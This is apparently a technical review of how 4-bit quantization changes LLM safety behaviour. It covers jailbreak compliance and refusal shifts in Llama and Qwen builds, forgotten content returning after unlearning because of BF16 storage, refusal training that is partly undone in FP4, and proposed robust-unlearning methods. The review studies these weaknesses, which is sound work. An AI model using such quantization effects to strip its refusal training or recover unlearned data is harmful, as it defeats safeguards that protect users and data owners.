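### AWQ and GPTQ on the same Llama model

If the exact error determines the shift, other 4-bit methods should give different results, and they did. AWQ reproduced Qwen's forced-start shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama's free-start shift. Q4_K_M, the usual 4-bit GGUF setting, did not clearly shift either model (−1.2 and +2.5 points), although it changed 15.8% and 11.5% of labels. Kadadekar also found little change in refusal with Q4_K_M.

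The two studies got different results for AWQ and GPTQ. Kaya's builds of Llama-3.2-3B complied with about as many jailbreaks as the original or fewer, while Kadadekar's builds of the same model refused far less often. The table compares the studies. Kadadekar's refusal rates come from the judge's labels in the Banterhearts report.

| | Kaya | Kadadekar |
|---|---|---|
| AWQ | compliance +1.0 (−3.0 to +4.8) | refusal −22.7 |
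| GPTQ | compliance −5.2 (−9.2 to −1.2) | refusal −21.8 |
| Original model | complied with 45.0% | refused 100% |
| Prompts | 400 jailbreaks | 220 plain requests and jailbreaks |
| Weights per group | 64 | 128 |
| Quantization tools | mlx-lm | AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ |
| Program for original and build | the same | different |
| Length limit | 128 tokens | 256 tokens |

The length limit is an unlikely cause, since tripling it left the shift of Kaya's default Llama build unchanged at −10.7 points on a subset of prompts. Larger groups make rounding coarser, but going from 64 to 128 weights per group makes the typical rounding step only about a tenth larger if the weights are roughly normally distributed. In Kaya's experiment, even doubling the whole rounding error made Llama more cautious.

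The tools are a more plausible cause, because different tools and sample texts produce different errors, and Kaya's results suggest that this can change the direction of a shift. The tools can also produce faulty builds, such as Kaya's GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B, which lost 9.3 nats per token and which Kaya excluded. Kadadekar's two Llama-3.2-3B builds don't look broken in this way, since their BERTScores hardly changed. The other quality scores of Kadadekar's GPTQ build rose, ROUGE-L by 17.7 points and coherence by 12.1.

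AWQ and GPTQ lost almost the same amount of refusal in Kadadekar's study, even though the two methods make different errors. Kaya compared each method's error in Llama with that of plain rounding, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated patterns, and got 0.13 for AWQ and 0.32 for GPTQ. The change of program discussed earlier is therefore a more likely cause of the similar losses. Kaya avoided this problem by comparing builds with an original in the same program. When a second program was necessary, Kaya sent it the prompts as ready-made tokens so that the template could not differ. The original Llama model's compliance then differed by only 0.8 points between the two programs.

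The prompts may have contributed as well. Kadadekar's original model refused everything according to the judge, so its refusal rate could only fall, while Kaya's could move in either direction. Kaya's default 4-bit build also complied with slightly fewer plain harmful requests than the original (4.4% versus 6.4%), but Kaya didn't try AWQ or GPTQ on them. Kadadekar counted refusals and Kaya counted compliance, so a rambling reply that neither refused nor helped would lower Kadadekar's refusal rate without raising Kaya's compliance rate.

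Running Kaya's AWQ and GPTQ builds and the original model in the same program on Kadadekar's 220 prompts would show whether the prompts are responsible. If refusal stayed near 100%, the cause would have to be Kadadekar's builds or the change of program.

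## Unlearned knowledge that returns after 4-bit quantization

In chat models, 4-bit rounding raised refusal in some builds and lowered it in others, but the best-known result in unlearning goes in one direction. In October 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported that 4-bit rounding brings back much of what a model had unlearned, and that methods that look very different at full precision score almost the same after rounding. Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, traced much of the effect to the way the unlearning software stored the weights.

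### Six unlearning methods

Training adjusts a model's weights to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Zhang and colleagues tested two losses for forgetting. The first, gradient ascent (GA), reverses ordinary training and makes the forget-set text less probable:

L_GA = average of log p(x) over the forget set

Here p(x) is the probability that the model gives to a text x. Since log p(x) can fall without limit, GA never stops pushing, and it can wreck the model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) compares the model with the original one:

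L_NPO = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β log(p(x) / p₀(x)))

In this formula, p₀(x) is the original model's probability for the text, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant, set to 0.1. At the start, when p and p₀ are equal, NPO pushes as hard as GA, but its push weakens as the text becomes less probable. Once a passage is ten billion times less probable than it was under the original model, NPO pushes with 18% of its initial strength. A 100-token passage reaches that point when each token's probability has fallen by only 21%.

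Neither loss protects the model's other knowledge, so four of the six methods add a second term:

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

The weight α sets how much L_retain counts. With gradient descent on the retain set (GDR), L_retain is the ordinary training loss on that set. With KL regularization (KLR), L_retain measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on the retain set have moved from the original model's. The six methods are GA and NPO, each used alone, with GDR, or with KLR.

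The data come from the MUSE benchmark. In News, the forget and retain sets are BBC articles published after August 2023, and the model is Llama-2-7B, which is older than the articles. In Books, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is a fan wiki about them. MUSE supplies an original model trained on both sets and a retrained model trained only on the retain set. Successful unlearning should produce a model close to the retrained one.

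### The scores at full precision, 8 bits and 4 bits

Three of the MUSE scores described earlier use ROUGE to compare the model's text with the correct text: verbatim (passages copied from the forget set), knowledge (answers to questions about the forget set) and utility (answers to questions about the retain set). GPT-4 wrote the questions.

For the privacy score, an attack tries to spot forget-set text by how probable the model finds it. The attack's AUC is 0.5 if it does no better than guessing, and the score is

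100 × (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) / AUC of the retrained model

A score of zero is ideal. At −100, the forget-set text always looks more familiar to the model than unseen text. On News, Yuan and Yuan report an AUC of about 0.48 for the retrained model, so the highest possible score is about +110. At that score, the forget-set text always looks less familiar than unseen text, which also reveals that it was in the forget set.

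The table shows Zhang and colleagues' News results for the four methods that protect utility. Cells with three numbers list full precision, 8 bits and 4 bits, in that order. Cells with two numbers omit 8 bits.

| Model | Verbatim | Knowledge | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 / 40.8 / 34.2 | 63.9 / 66.4 / 54.4 | −99.8 / −99.8 | 55.2 / 48.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 / 18.5 | 33.1 / 36.0 | 0.0 / −2.2 | 55.0 / 46.5 |
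| GA + GDR | 0.0 / 0.0 / 25.0 | 28.9 / 26.9 / 50.1 | 87.1 / −99.1 | 34.2 / 47.7 |
| GA + KLR | 14.1 / 15.3 / 33.8 | 27.1 / 29.0 / 50.9 | −91.6 / −99.8 | 23.1 / 45.8 |
| NPO + GDR | 0.3 / 0.1 / 33.2 | 46.1 / 44.2 / 51.4 | 107.2 / −99.8 | 38.6 / 48.2 |
| NPO + KLR | 16.6 / 17.0 / 34.1 | 36.6 / 37.2 / 53.7 | −94.0 / −99.8 | 33.3 / 48.8 |

Rounding to 8 bits changed the unlearned models' knowledge scores by at most 2 points. At 4 bits, all four models scored much like the quantized original model. GA alone scored zero on verbatim text, knowledge and utility at every precision because it had destroyed the model.

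Zhang and colleagues report that, of the knowledge they should have removed, the protected methods retained 21% at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. Adding up the verbatim and knowledge scores on News and Books and dividing the total by the original model's total at the same precision gives both figures. The 83% is therefore relative to a quantized original that had itself lost some knowledge. Relative to the full-precision original, it would be 62%.

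These percentages should also be compared with the retrained model's score rather than with zero. By the same calculation, the retrained model "retains" 34% at full precision and 44% at 4 bits, although it never saw the forget set, because common phrases and good guesses raise its score. At full precision, the unlearned models thus scored below the retrained model. At 4 bits, their score was about 70% of the way from the retrained model's to the original model's.

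### Methods that become hard to tell apart

The four methods' knowledge scores on News span 19 points at full precision (27.1 to 46.1) but only 3.6 points at 4 bits, where the methods' ranking depends on the quantizer.

| Knowledge score on News | GA + GDR | GA + KLR | NPO + GDR | NPO + KLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 28.9 | 27.1 | 46.1 | 36.6 |
| 4-bit round-to-nearest | 50.1 | 50.9 | 51.4 | 53.7 |
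| 4-bit AWQ | 50.7 | 49.8 | 49.6 | 52.0 |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 50.4 | 49.3 | 48.9 | 51.1 |

NPO + GDR has the worst score at full precision and the best under AWQ and GPTQ. Its lead under quantization doesn't justify choosing it, because the lead is less than half a point and Zhang and colleagues report only one score per combination, without error bars. Retraining with another seed could easily change the order.

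Some differences between unlearning methods remain after 4-bit quantization. On Books, the quantized original model had a verbatim score of 85.3, and three of the methods scored between 66.0 and 75.6. GA + GDR scored 17.9, close to the quantized retrained model's 13.6. A publisher worried about copied passages would still have reason to prefer GA + GDR at 4 bits, although its knowledge score of 33.7 was no better than the others'.

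Full-precision scores can be a poor guide to 4-bit scores, as a repetition of GA + GDR on News shows. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) used a different weight for the retain term than Zhang and colleagues did. The resulting model was useless at full precision, with a utility score of 0.7, compared with 34.2 for Zhang and colleagues' model. At 4 bits, the two models scored nearly the same: 49.0 and 47.7 for utility, 49.5 and 50.1 for knowledge, and 24.4 and 25.0 for verbatim text.

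Zhang and colleagues found partial recovery on a second benchmark, RWKU, which tests whether a model has forgotten a famous person. After GA, the score for answering questions about the person rose from 27.6 to 49.3 at 4 bits, compared with 76.4 for the original model at full precision. After NPO, it rose only from 36.1 to 42.7. With a third method, which trained the model to reply "I do not know the answer", the score rose from 25.7 to 47.3.

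Methods that alter a model's internal representations gave mixed results. One of them, RMU, reduced the Books model's knowledge and utility scores to zero, and 4-bit rounding raised them to 29.3 and 41.8. *KUDA* (2026), which proposes another, reports no consistent recovery at 4 bits, with some loss of utility.

### Two sets of full-precision scores for Books

Zhang and colleagues report the Books results twice, once in their main comparison and once beside their proposed method. The 4-bit scores are identical, but the full-precision scores differ for three methods.

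| Method | Verbatim, main comparison | Verbatim, later table | Verbatim, 4 bits | Knowledge, main comparison | Knowledge, later table | Knowledge, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA + KLR | 13.0 | 23.8 | 75.6 | 15.1 | 25.1 | 34.6 |
| NPO + GDR | 0.4 | 3.2 | 66.0 | 13.4 | 27.4 | 31.9 |
| NPO + KLR | 12.4 | 22.6 | 70.9 | 13.7 | 22.7 | 34.2 |

The paper's appendix reports the same settings both times and doesn't explain the difference. The two sets may come from separate unlearning runs. If so, at least one didn't come from the models that were later quantized.

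The choice of figures matters a great deal for knowledge but hardly at all for verbatim text, because the text returns so strongly. Quantization raises the knowledge score of NPO + GDR by 18.5 points in the main comparison but by 4.5 points in the later table. Using the later figures changes the average retained knowledge from 21% to 26%.

### The explanation by shared rounded values

Zhang and colleagues think 4-bit rounding erases the small updates made by unlearning. The updates are small because unlearning methods use a low learning rate, which limits how far each training step moves a weight, and because the retain term discourages large changes. The learning rate in these experiments was 0.00001, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 8B with a peak rate of 0.0003.

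Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.4. The earlier formula gives a step of 0.4/8 = 0.05 at 4 bits and 0.4/128 = 0.003125 at 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.110 to 0.113, its 4-bit value is 0.10 both before and after. Its 8-bit value changes from 0.1094 to 0.1125, so the 8-bit model keeps the update.

Mishra and Mehreen compared a model's weights before and after unlearning with GA + GDR. Unlearning changed the weights by an average of 0.00003 and left 83% of them unchanged. After 4-bit rounding, more than 99.9% of the weights had the same value in both models.

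About 99% of the weights also had the same value at 8 bits, where Zhang and colleagues found that forgetting survives, so a high share of identical values is not enough to bring knowledge back. The count used very coarse rounding, with one step size for each weight matrix or for the whole model, and the whole-model step at 4 bits was 0.27. In GPTQ builds of a Llama-2-7B model with groups of 128 weights, the typical step was only about 0.007, going by Yuan and Yuan's figures.

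### Why a small update should survive on average

A weight near a rounding boundary can change by much less than the step size and still make the rounded models differ, although Zhang and colleagues write that the change must exceed the step size. With a step of 0.05, the boundary between 0.10 and 0.15 is at 0.125, so when a weight moves from 0.124 to 0.127, its rounded value changes from 0.10 to 0.15.

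If the weights lie evenly within the steps, a move of 0.003 crosses a boundary in 0.003/0.05 = 6% of cases. Each of these weights then moves by 0.05, almost 17 times as far as unlearning moved it. The average change after rounding is 6% of 0.05, which is 0.003, exactly the size of the original update. In general, for an update d that is smaller than the step Δ:

chance of crossing = d/Δ, average change = d, variance = Δd − d²

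Yuan and Yuan prove the same result, which comes from older work on adding noise before rounding a signal. The variance matters less for a model's outputs than for any single weight, because the outputs depend on sums over thousands of weights. If 10,000 weights each move by 0.003 in the same direction, the total change is 30 before rounding and 30 ± 1.2 afterwards.

By this argument, rounding to 4 bits should make an update noisier but not remove it. The noise might still bring knowledge back if small changes to the weights could reverse the forgetting, but it can't easily explain the utility scores. Quantization lowered the original model's utility on News from 55.2 to 48.2, as expected, yet it raised the utility of all four protected models. The model unlearned with NPO alone went from 0.0 to 27.9. Random errors don't restore lost utility, so rounding must have undone part of the update.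 One of the calculation's assumptions must therefore be false for these models.

### Weights that cannot move in BF16

Yuan and Yuan show that the assumption of evenly spread weights fails. Zhang and colleagues' software stores the weights in BF16 during unlearning and rounds each one to the nearest BF16 number after every step. Near 0.11, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0005 apart, so a step must move a weight by at least half of that, about 0.00024, to change its stored value. At a learning rate of 0.00001, a typical step is at most about 0.00001, so the weight rounds back to its old value every time, just as 256 stays at 256 in BF16 however often one adds 1. The weight in the example above could therefore never have moved from 0.110 to 0.113.

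Smaller numbers are closer together in BF16, and below about 0.0039 the gaps are narrow enough for such steps to change a weight. When Yuan and Yuan ran the software on News with NPO + GDR, 83% of the weights never changed, the same share that Mishra and Mehreen had found. About 99% of the weights that changed were smaller than 0.0039 in absolute value, although only 17.5% of the model's weights are that small.

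Round-to-nearest quantization turns every weight within half a step of zero into zero. If half a step is larger than 0.0039, almost all the weights that unlearning moved become zero in both the original and the unlearned model, and the update disappears.

FP4, a 4-bit format in the quantization library bitsandbytes, has a similar weakness. Its smallest nonzero value is 1/192 of the largest weight in the group, and the next is 1/6. Weights near zero therefore round to nearly the same values whether or not unlearning changed them.

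### Changing only how the weights are stored

To test this, Yuan and Yuan kept the method, data and learning rate the same and changed only the rounding after each step. Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random, with the odds set so that the result is correct on average. An update one tenth the size of the gap has a one in ten chance of moving the weight by the full gap, so small updates add up. The table shows verbatim scores after ten epochs (passes through the data), averaged over three seeds. "GPTQ by row" uses one scale for a whole row of a weight matrix, which is coarser than the usual scale per group. NF4, another 4-bit format in bitsandbytes, has values more closely spaced near zero.

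| Model | Weights moved | Full precision | FP4 | GPTQ by row | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 57.0 | 46.8 | 43.1 | 50.3 |
| Retrained | – | 20.0 | 20.0 | 19.4 | 20.8 |
| Unlearned, BF16 to nearest | 17% | 0.0 | 30.2 | 19.0 | 1.4 |
| Unlearned, BF16 stochastic | 92% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Unlearned, FP32 | 100% | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The text did not return with stochastic rounding or FP32 storage. All the quantizers add rounding errors to these models too, so rounding errors alone do not bring the text back. Results can also differ greatly between 4-bit formats. In the table, the ordinary BF16 model scored 30.2 in FP4 and only 1.4 in NF4.

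The retrained model's verbatim score is 19.0, so the GPTQ result on this measure shows a return to normal text but not to memorized text. However, the privacy score does show a leak, since it fell from +109.5 to −70.7.

After ten epochs, however, every unlearned model was near the upper limit of the privacy score, and the models with finer storage had changed more overall. A larger update is harder for quantization to erase, wherever it lies. Yuan and Yuan therefore repeated the comparison with models stopped early, when the privacy score was closest to zero. Quantizing these models to FP4 raised the verbatim score from 9.1 to 34.0 with ordinary BF16 storage, from 10.8 to 12.8 with stochastic rounding and from 12.7 to 14.8 with FP32. The FP32 update was only 25% larger than the ordinary BF16 one, so size is unlikely to explain the difference. In a second set of training runs, the score rose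 by 24.3 points with ordinary BF16 and by 1.9 with stochastic rounding.

In another experiment, the two researchers used FP32 instead of BF16 to unlearn a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. They allowed only about 9% of the weights to change. When these were the weights nearest zero, converting the model to FP4 raised the probability of the forgotten answers by 26.2 points. The probability fell by 0.9 points when the same number of weights were chosen at random, and by 1.5 points when large weights were chosen. Restricting updates to weights near zero is therefore enough to make the forgotten answers return, and BF16 matters because it restricts updates in this way.

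### Update size, noise and the type of knowledge

How much knowledge returns depends on both which weights change and how far they move. When Yuan and Yuan trained the 7-billion-parameter News model in FP32 and let only the weights below 0.0039 move, FP4 raised its verbatim score to 8.0, compared with 30 with ordinary BF16 storage. In the small TOFU model, a 40% higher learning rate cut the return in FP4 from 26.3 to 7.4 points, although 99.7% of the changed weights still lay near zero. Most of these checks used a single seed.

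Strong noise can also bring back unlearned text. With plain 4-bit rounding and one scale shared by 512 weights or a whole row, stochastic storage reduced the return by only 30% to 50%. The updates in those models were not confined near zero, so the rest of the return probably comes from the size of the rounding errors. Adding random noise of the same size as the rounding error, as in Kaya's control, would test this directly, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Yuan and Yuan tried it on an unlearned model.

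The evidence that unlearned content returns is weaker for knowledge than for copied text. In the ordinary BF16 model after ten epochs, the knowledge score was 49.4 at full precision and 48.4 in FP4. NPO + GDR had removed few of the facts, so few could return. Zhang and colleagues found their largest increases in knowledge with GA, but Yuan and Yuan did not repeat the News experiment with GA. On TOFU, Yuan and Yuan did see answers return in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model unlearned with NPO. Quantizing to FP4 raised the probability of the forgotten answers from 14.1% to 35.8% with ordinary storage and from 2.9% to 3.6% with stochastic rounding.

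The two studies also got different results with AWQ and GPTQ. For NPO + GDR on News, Zhang and colleagues report verbatim scores of 29.4 with AWQ and 30.1 with GPTQ, while Yuan and Yuan got 0.21 or less with either method, using groups of 128 weights. Zhang and colleagues don't state their group size. Larger groups could explain part of the gap, but not easily all of it, because Yuan and Yuan's GPTQ score reached only 19.0 even with one scale per row.

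A test with one seed and four group sizes supports the idea of a threshold, but only for verbatim text. The test used one of the models stopped early, which had a verbatim score of 9.1 and a privacy score of +26.8 before quantization.

| GPTQ setting | Half-width of the zone that becomes zero | Verbatim | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 64 | 0.0032 | 7.8 | +30.0 |
| Groups of 128 | 0.0035 | 11.2 | −3.1 |
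| Groups of 256 | 0.0038 | 11.0 | −50.6 |
| One scale per row | 0.0049 | 19.2 | −99.5 |

The verbatim score jumps when the zone extends past 0.0039, but the privacy score worsens steadily before that. A laboratory that checked only for copied text would conclude that groups of 256 are safe, even though an outsider could already tell that the model had seen the articles.

### Rankings that depend on storage precision

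The format used during unlearning can change a comparison even if nobody quantizes the model afterward. Yuan and Yuan ran NPO and GradDiff, their name for gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set, on a small Qwen model. The table gives the probability, in percent, of the correct answers on TOFU's forget and retain sets, measured at full precision. The rows for unlearned models are averages over three seeds.

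| Storage | NPO: forget set | NPO: retain set | GradDiff: forget set | GradDiff: retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 91.7 | 90.7 | 91.7 | 90.7 |
| BF16 to nearest | 49.7 | 51.7 | 68.5 | 86.4 |
| BF16 stochastic | 5.7 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 26.1 |

With ordinary BF16 storage, GradDiff forgets less than NPO and preserves far more of the retain set. With stochastic rounding, GradDiff forgets everything in the forget set but does very poorly on the retain set, while NPO does well on both. The scores differ by tens of points, and the standard deviations between seeds on the forget set were below one point. A fairer comparison would adjust the learning rate for each method and storage format, because the same rate has a stronger effect with finer storage.

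Researchers may choose between these formats without noticing. Yuan and Yuan examined seven public unlearning repositories and found that five store weights in BF16 with ordinary rounding when run on a single GPU. In OpenUnlearning, one of the most widely used, the format depends on the number of GPUs. On one GPU, 88% to 95% of the weights stayed frozen in their tests. The standard launcher for several GPUs keeps an FP32 copy of the weights, which should prevent freezing, but they inferred this from the code and did not measure it. If they are right, two laboratories could run the same method with the same settings and disagree about whether the unlearning survives quantization because one used a single GPU and the other used several.

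Rounding to 4 bits can also undo a short round of refusal training. Yuan and Yuan trained the small Qwen model for 150 steps to refuse unsafe requests and tested it on 100 new ones with greedy decoding. With ordinary BF16 storage, the model refused 99.0% at full precision, 96.7% in NF4 and 48.3% in FP4. With stochastic rounding, it refused 99.3% at full precision and 99.7% in FP4. Both versions had mostly learned a stock refusal, since they also refused more than 90% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Released chat models may not have the same weakness, because they go through much longer training, often at higher learning rates.

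## Unlearning methods designed to survive quantization

Quantizing a model to 4 bits can reverse ordinary unlearning, because ordinary unlearning changes the weights very little and mostly changes weights near zero. Since 2024, researchers have tried to prevent this by making larger changes to the weights or by simulating the rounding during unlearning. Some of the improvements are far too large to be due to chance. But the published results rarely show whether one method is better than another, because most papers report only one score per setting.

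### Larger updates to a few modules

Zhang and colleagues proposed the first remedy, SURE, alongside their original finding. SURE measures the size of the forget loss's gradient for each module of the network, such as an attention head or a feed-forward layer, to estimate how strongly the loss depends on that module's weights. It then updates only the 1%, 5% or 10% of modules with the largest gradients, using a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the rate in the paper's other experiments. Updating so few modules should limit the damage that such a high rate does to the model's other knowledge.

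The higher learning rate may also reduce the BF16 freeze that Yuan and Yuan later described, because the largest weights that can change are then about 0.031 in size, up from about 0.0039. Many of the weights that become able to change are too large for 4-bit rounding to turn into zero.

On Books, SURE lowered the 4-bit verbatim score of NPO + GDR from 66.0 to 0.0, but it also lowered 4-bit utility from 53.2 to 43.2. Applied to GA + GDR, SURE reduced the model's score on general factual questions from 6.7 to zero, even at full precision.

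On News, SURE was stable partly because it removed less before quantization. At full precision, adding SURE to NPO + GDR raised the verbatim score from 0.3 to 23.4, and quantization lowered it to 21.1. Both scores are close to the retrained model's, which is a good result for copied text. But the privacy score was −99.5 before quantization, so an outsider could still tell that the articles had been in the training data.

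Zhang and colleagues describe SURE as highly sensitive to its settings and report one score for each setting. In their News results, GA + KLR with SURE appears in two tables at full precision with the same stated settings, but its verbatim score is 19.6 in one and 25.2 in the other. If these are separate runs, chance can move a score by more than 5 points. That is small compared with a drop of 66 points, but large enough to matter when comparing remedies.

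### Low-rank adapters

Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, freeze the original weights W₀ and train a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (a/r) × B × A

B has only r columns and A has r rows, with r between 16 and 128, and a is a scaling constant. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and r = 16, the two adapter matrices hold about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Adapters tolerate high learning rates, here 0.0001 or 0.0007. The team adds the trained adapter product to W₀ before quantizing. Small steps can therefore accumulate in the adapter, and their total is rounded to the coarser grid of the large weights only once.

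On Books, quantizing from full precision to 4 bits changed the verbatim score of NPO + GDR with adapters from 22.7 to 20.3 and its utility from 59.7 to 58.1. Without adapters, the verbatim score fell from 54.6 to 41.2 and utility from 60.1 to 50.2. Adapters barely changed the full-precision utility of NPO + GDR, but they lowered that of NPO + KLR from 60.3 to 41.8.

These results can't show that adapters prevent forgotten text from returning, because almost none returned without them. Without adapters, quantization lowered 13 of the four protected methods' 16 verbatim and knowledge scores on the two datasets, left two at zero and raised one by a single point. Some of the ordinary models had hardly unlearned anything. On News, GA + GDR had a verbatim score of 52.2 at full precision, compared with 56.9 for the original model. The same method scored zero in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.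 There is better support for the claim that adapters often preserve utility at 4 bits. Abitante and colleagues report only one score per setting, without error bars.

### Margins on the output scores

QUAIL, from Mishra and Mehreen, adds a penalty to GA + GDR. For each forget example, it compares the unlearned model's score z′ for every token with the original model's score z:

L_margin = average over tokens of max(0, 0.5 − |z′ − z|)

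The penalty disappears once every score has moved by at least 0.5. Mishra and Mehreen call this quantization-aware, but their training never rounds the weights. They argue that a large change in the outputs requires weight changes large enough to cross rounding boundaries, but many tiny weight changes can also add up to a large change in the output, as happens in ordinary unlearning. Raising every score by 0.5 would also remove the penalty without changing any token's probability, since the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

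The News results are also weak. The 4-bit verbatim score was 24.4 without the penalty and ranged from 24.2 to 37.0 across ten settings with it. Nine of the ten settings were worse than no penalty. The best setting improved the score by 0.2 points but lowered utility by 3.5 points. Another setting, which the paper highlights, had an almost perfect privacy score of 0.6 at full precision but −99.8 at 4 bits. All runs used seed 42. Two settings have 4-bit scores that are identical to four decimal places, despite different scores at full precision, so one row is probably a copying error.

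Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, use a different kind of margin. At each position in a forget passage, their method (MASC) compares the score of the original next token, z_y, with the scores z_v of the model's most likely alternatives. In its simplest form, the margin is

m = z_y − log Σ exp(z_v)

MASC training lowers the margin wherever it exceeds a threshold and leaves other positions alone. It stops once the share of positions in a small sample that are still above the threshold falls to 10% on Books or 55% on News. The method is designed mainly for speed, and on News it took 139 seconds, compared with 4,063 for NPO + KLR.

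An appendix reports tests of the models at 4 bits. On Books, MASC's verbatim score stayed at 0.9, while the scores for NPO + KLR and SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, rose from 0 to 49.2 and 71.3. On News, MASC's score rose from 1.1 to 5.8 and NPO + KLR's from 6.3 to 39.4. At full precision, MASC reduced utility much more on News, from 54.9 in the original model to 23.1, than on Books, from 69.1 to 65.3. The appendix doesn't give utility at 4 bits.

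Di Gennaro and colleagues used five seeds on TOFU but don't state the number for MUSE, and their 4-bit scores have no error bars. On TOFU, MASC's main forgetting score averaged 0.629 with a standard deviation of 0.142, so its lead over GradDiff's 0.598 is weak evidence that it forgets better. Variation of that size couldn't explain a gap of 70 points on Books. But the margin may not have caused that gap, because MASC also trains adapters at a learning rate of 0.0001. Testing the same adapters with NPO would show how much the margin adds.

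### A flatter loss landscape

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, start from how a rounding error e changes the loss:

change in loss ≈ g·e + ½ e·H·e

If the loss is steep or sharply curved around the unlearned model, a small rounding error can undo the forgetting. One method looks for weights where the forget loss curves much more sharply than the retain loss, estimating the curvature from squared gradients. When it calculates the forget loss during unlearning, it rounds the rows that contain the most sensitive weights, as the quantizer later will. It updates only the layers that matter much more for forgetting than for retaining.

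The table gives 4-bit scores on News in the order verbatim, knowledge, utility. The quantized retrained model scored 18.5, 36.0 and 46.5.

| Method | No remedy | SURE | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA + GDR | 25.0 / 50.1 / 47.7 | 21.2 / 34.6 / 32.0 | 21.1 / 28.3 / 32.8 |
| GA + KLR | 33.8 / 50.9 / 45.8 | 19.3 / 34.6 / 32.5 | 22.2 / 33.0 / 38.9 |
| NPO + GDR | 33.2 / 51.4 / 48.2 | 21.1 / 35.9 / 32.0 | 21.8 / 34.3 / 37.2 |
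| NPO + KLR | 34.1 / 53.7 / 48.8 | 19.1 / 29.3 / 30.7 | 22.9 / 29.3 / 31.6 |

Both remedies lower the knowledge score by 15 to 24 points with all four methods, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. They also lower utility by 7 to 18 points, which means that much of the knowledge they remove is knowledge the model should have kept.

The evidence that the newer remedy beats SURE is much weaker. Wang and colleagues report that it improves the gap between utility and knowledge by up to 8.0 points for GA + KLR, but by only 0.9 for NPO + KLR. Each score appears to come from one run, and the SURE scores exactly match those Zhang and colleagues published, so Wang and colleagues probably copied them instead of running SURE again. SURE's two verbatim scores for GA + KLR differ by 5.6 points, so an 8-point advantage could easily shrink or disappear with other seeds.

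### DurableUn's test and objective

Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, report 4-bit scores for individual seeds, which the other studies do not. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to forget 400 question-and-answer pairs from TOFU while retaining another 3,600. The main weights were in NF4 and the rank-16 adapters in BF16. Khan and Sohel tested seven existing methods for 300 steps each.

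To imitate 4-bit quantization, they round each weight to the nearest multiple of a step size. Each row of weights has its own step size, equal to the row's largest absolute weight divided by 7. They describe this as rounding in the space of the adapter weights, which is different from quantizing the complete model to 4 bits in the ordinary way. The table gives accuracy for seed 42, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

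| Method | Forget set, BF16 | Retain set, BF16 | Forget set, simulated 8-bit | Forget set, simulated 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.028 | 0.521 | 0.000 | 0.262 |
| SCRUB | 0.037 | 0.526 | 0.000 | 0.212 |
| GradDiff | 0.008 | 0.510 | 0.000 | 0.151 |
| SalUn | 0.011 | 0.541 | 0.000 | 0.051 |
| NPO | 0.636 | 0.624 | 0.000 | 0.613 |
| RMU | 0.580 | 0.565 | 0.000 | 0.559 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.575 | 0.558 | 0.000 | 0.555 |
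| DurableUn | 0.040 | 0.045 | 0.000 | 0.044 |

NPO, RMU and AlphaEdit had not unlearned the answers even before quantization. The other four existing methods had unlearned them, but quantizing the model to 4 bits restored some of what they had removed.

DurableUn tries to prevent this by minimizing

L = −L_f(θ) − α × L_f(Q(θ)) + λ × L_r(θ)

L_f and L_r are the ordinary training losses on the forget and retain sets, θ is the weights, and Q(θ) is the weights after simulated rounding. The first term performs gradient ascent on the forget loss, the second does the same for the rounded model, and the third protects performance on the retain set. Rounding is a step function whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it would normally give training no direction in which to move the weights. DurableUn therefore calculates the loss with rounded weights but passes the gradient back as if no rounding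 had taken place, a technique called the straight-through estimator. It leaves out the second term for the first 100 steps because including it from the start slowed forgetting.

One DurableUn result fits poorly with the idea that the problem lies in the adapters. When the paper simulated rounding only in the adapters during training, 4-bit forget accuracy was 0.169. It fell to 0.044 only when the simulation covered all the linear layers.

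### The claimed three-way conflict

DurableUn passes its own test, which requires forget accuracy of at most 0.05 at BF16, 8 bits and 4 bits. But a model that had lost all its knowledge would also pass, and DurableUn's retain accuracy is about 0.05, compared with 0.52 for gradient ascent.

Khan and Sohel varied α to look for a compromise. At α = 1, retain accuracy was 0.317, but forget accuracy at BF16 was 0.275, so the model had not forgotten enough. At 1.5 and above, every model forgot enough, but retain accuracy stayed near 0.045. They conclude that no configuration they tested keeps forget accuracy at or below 0.05 at both BF16 and 4 bits while retaining accuracy of at least 0.50 on the retain set.

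The paper's appendix contains a counterexample from SalUn, a method that updates only the weights that most affect the forget loss. SalUn's published settings use a higher learning rate and 500 steps instead of 300. With those settings and seed 42, its forget accuracy was 0.013 at BF16 and 0.044 at 4 bits, and its retain accuracy was 0.564.

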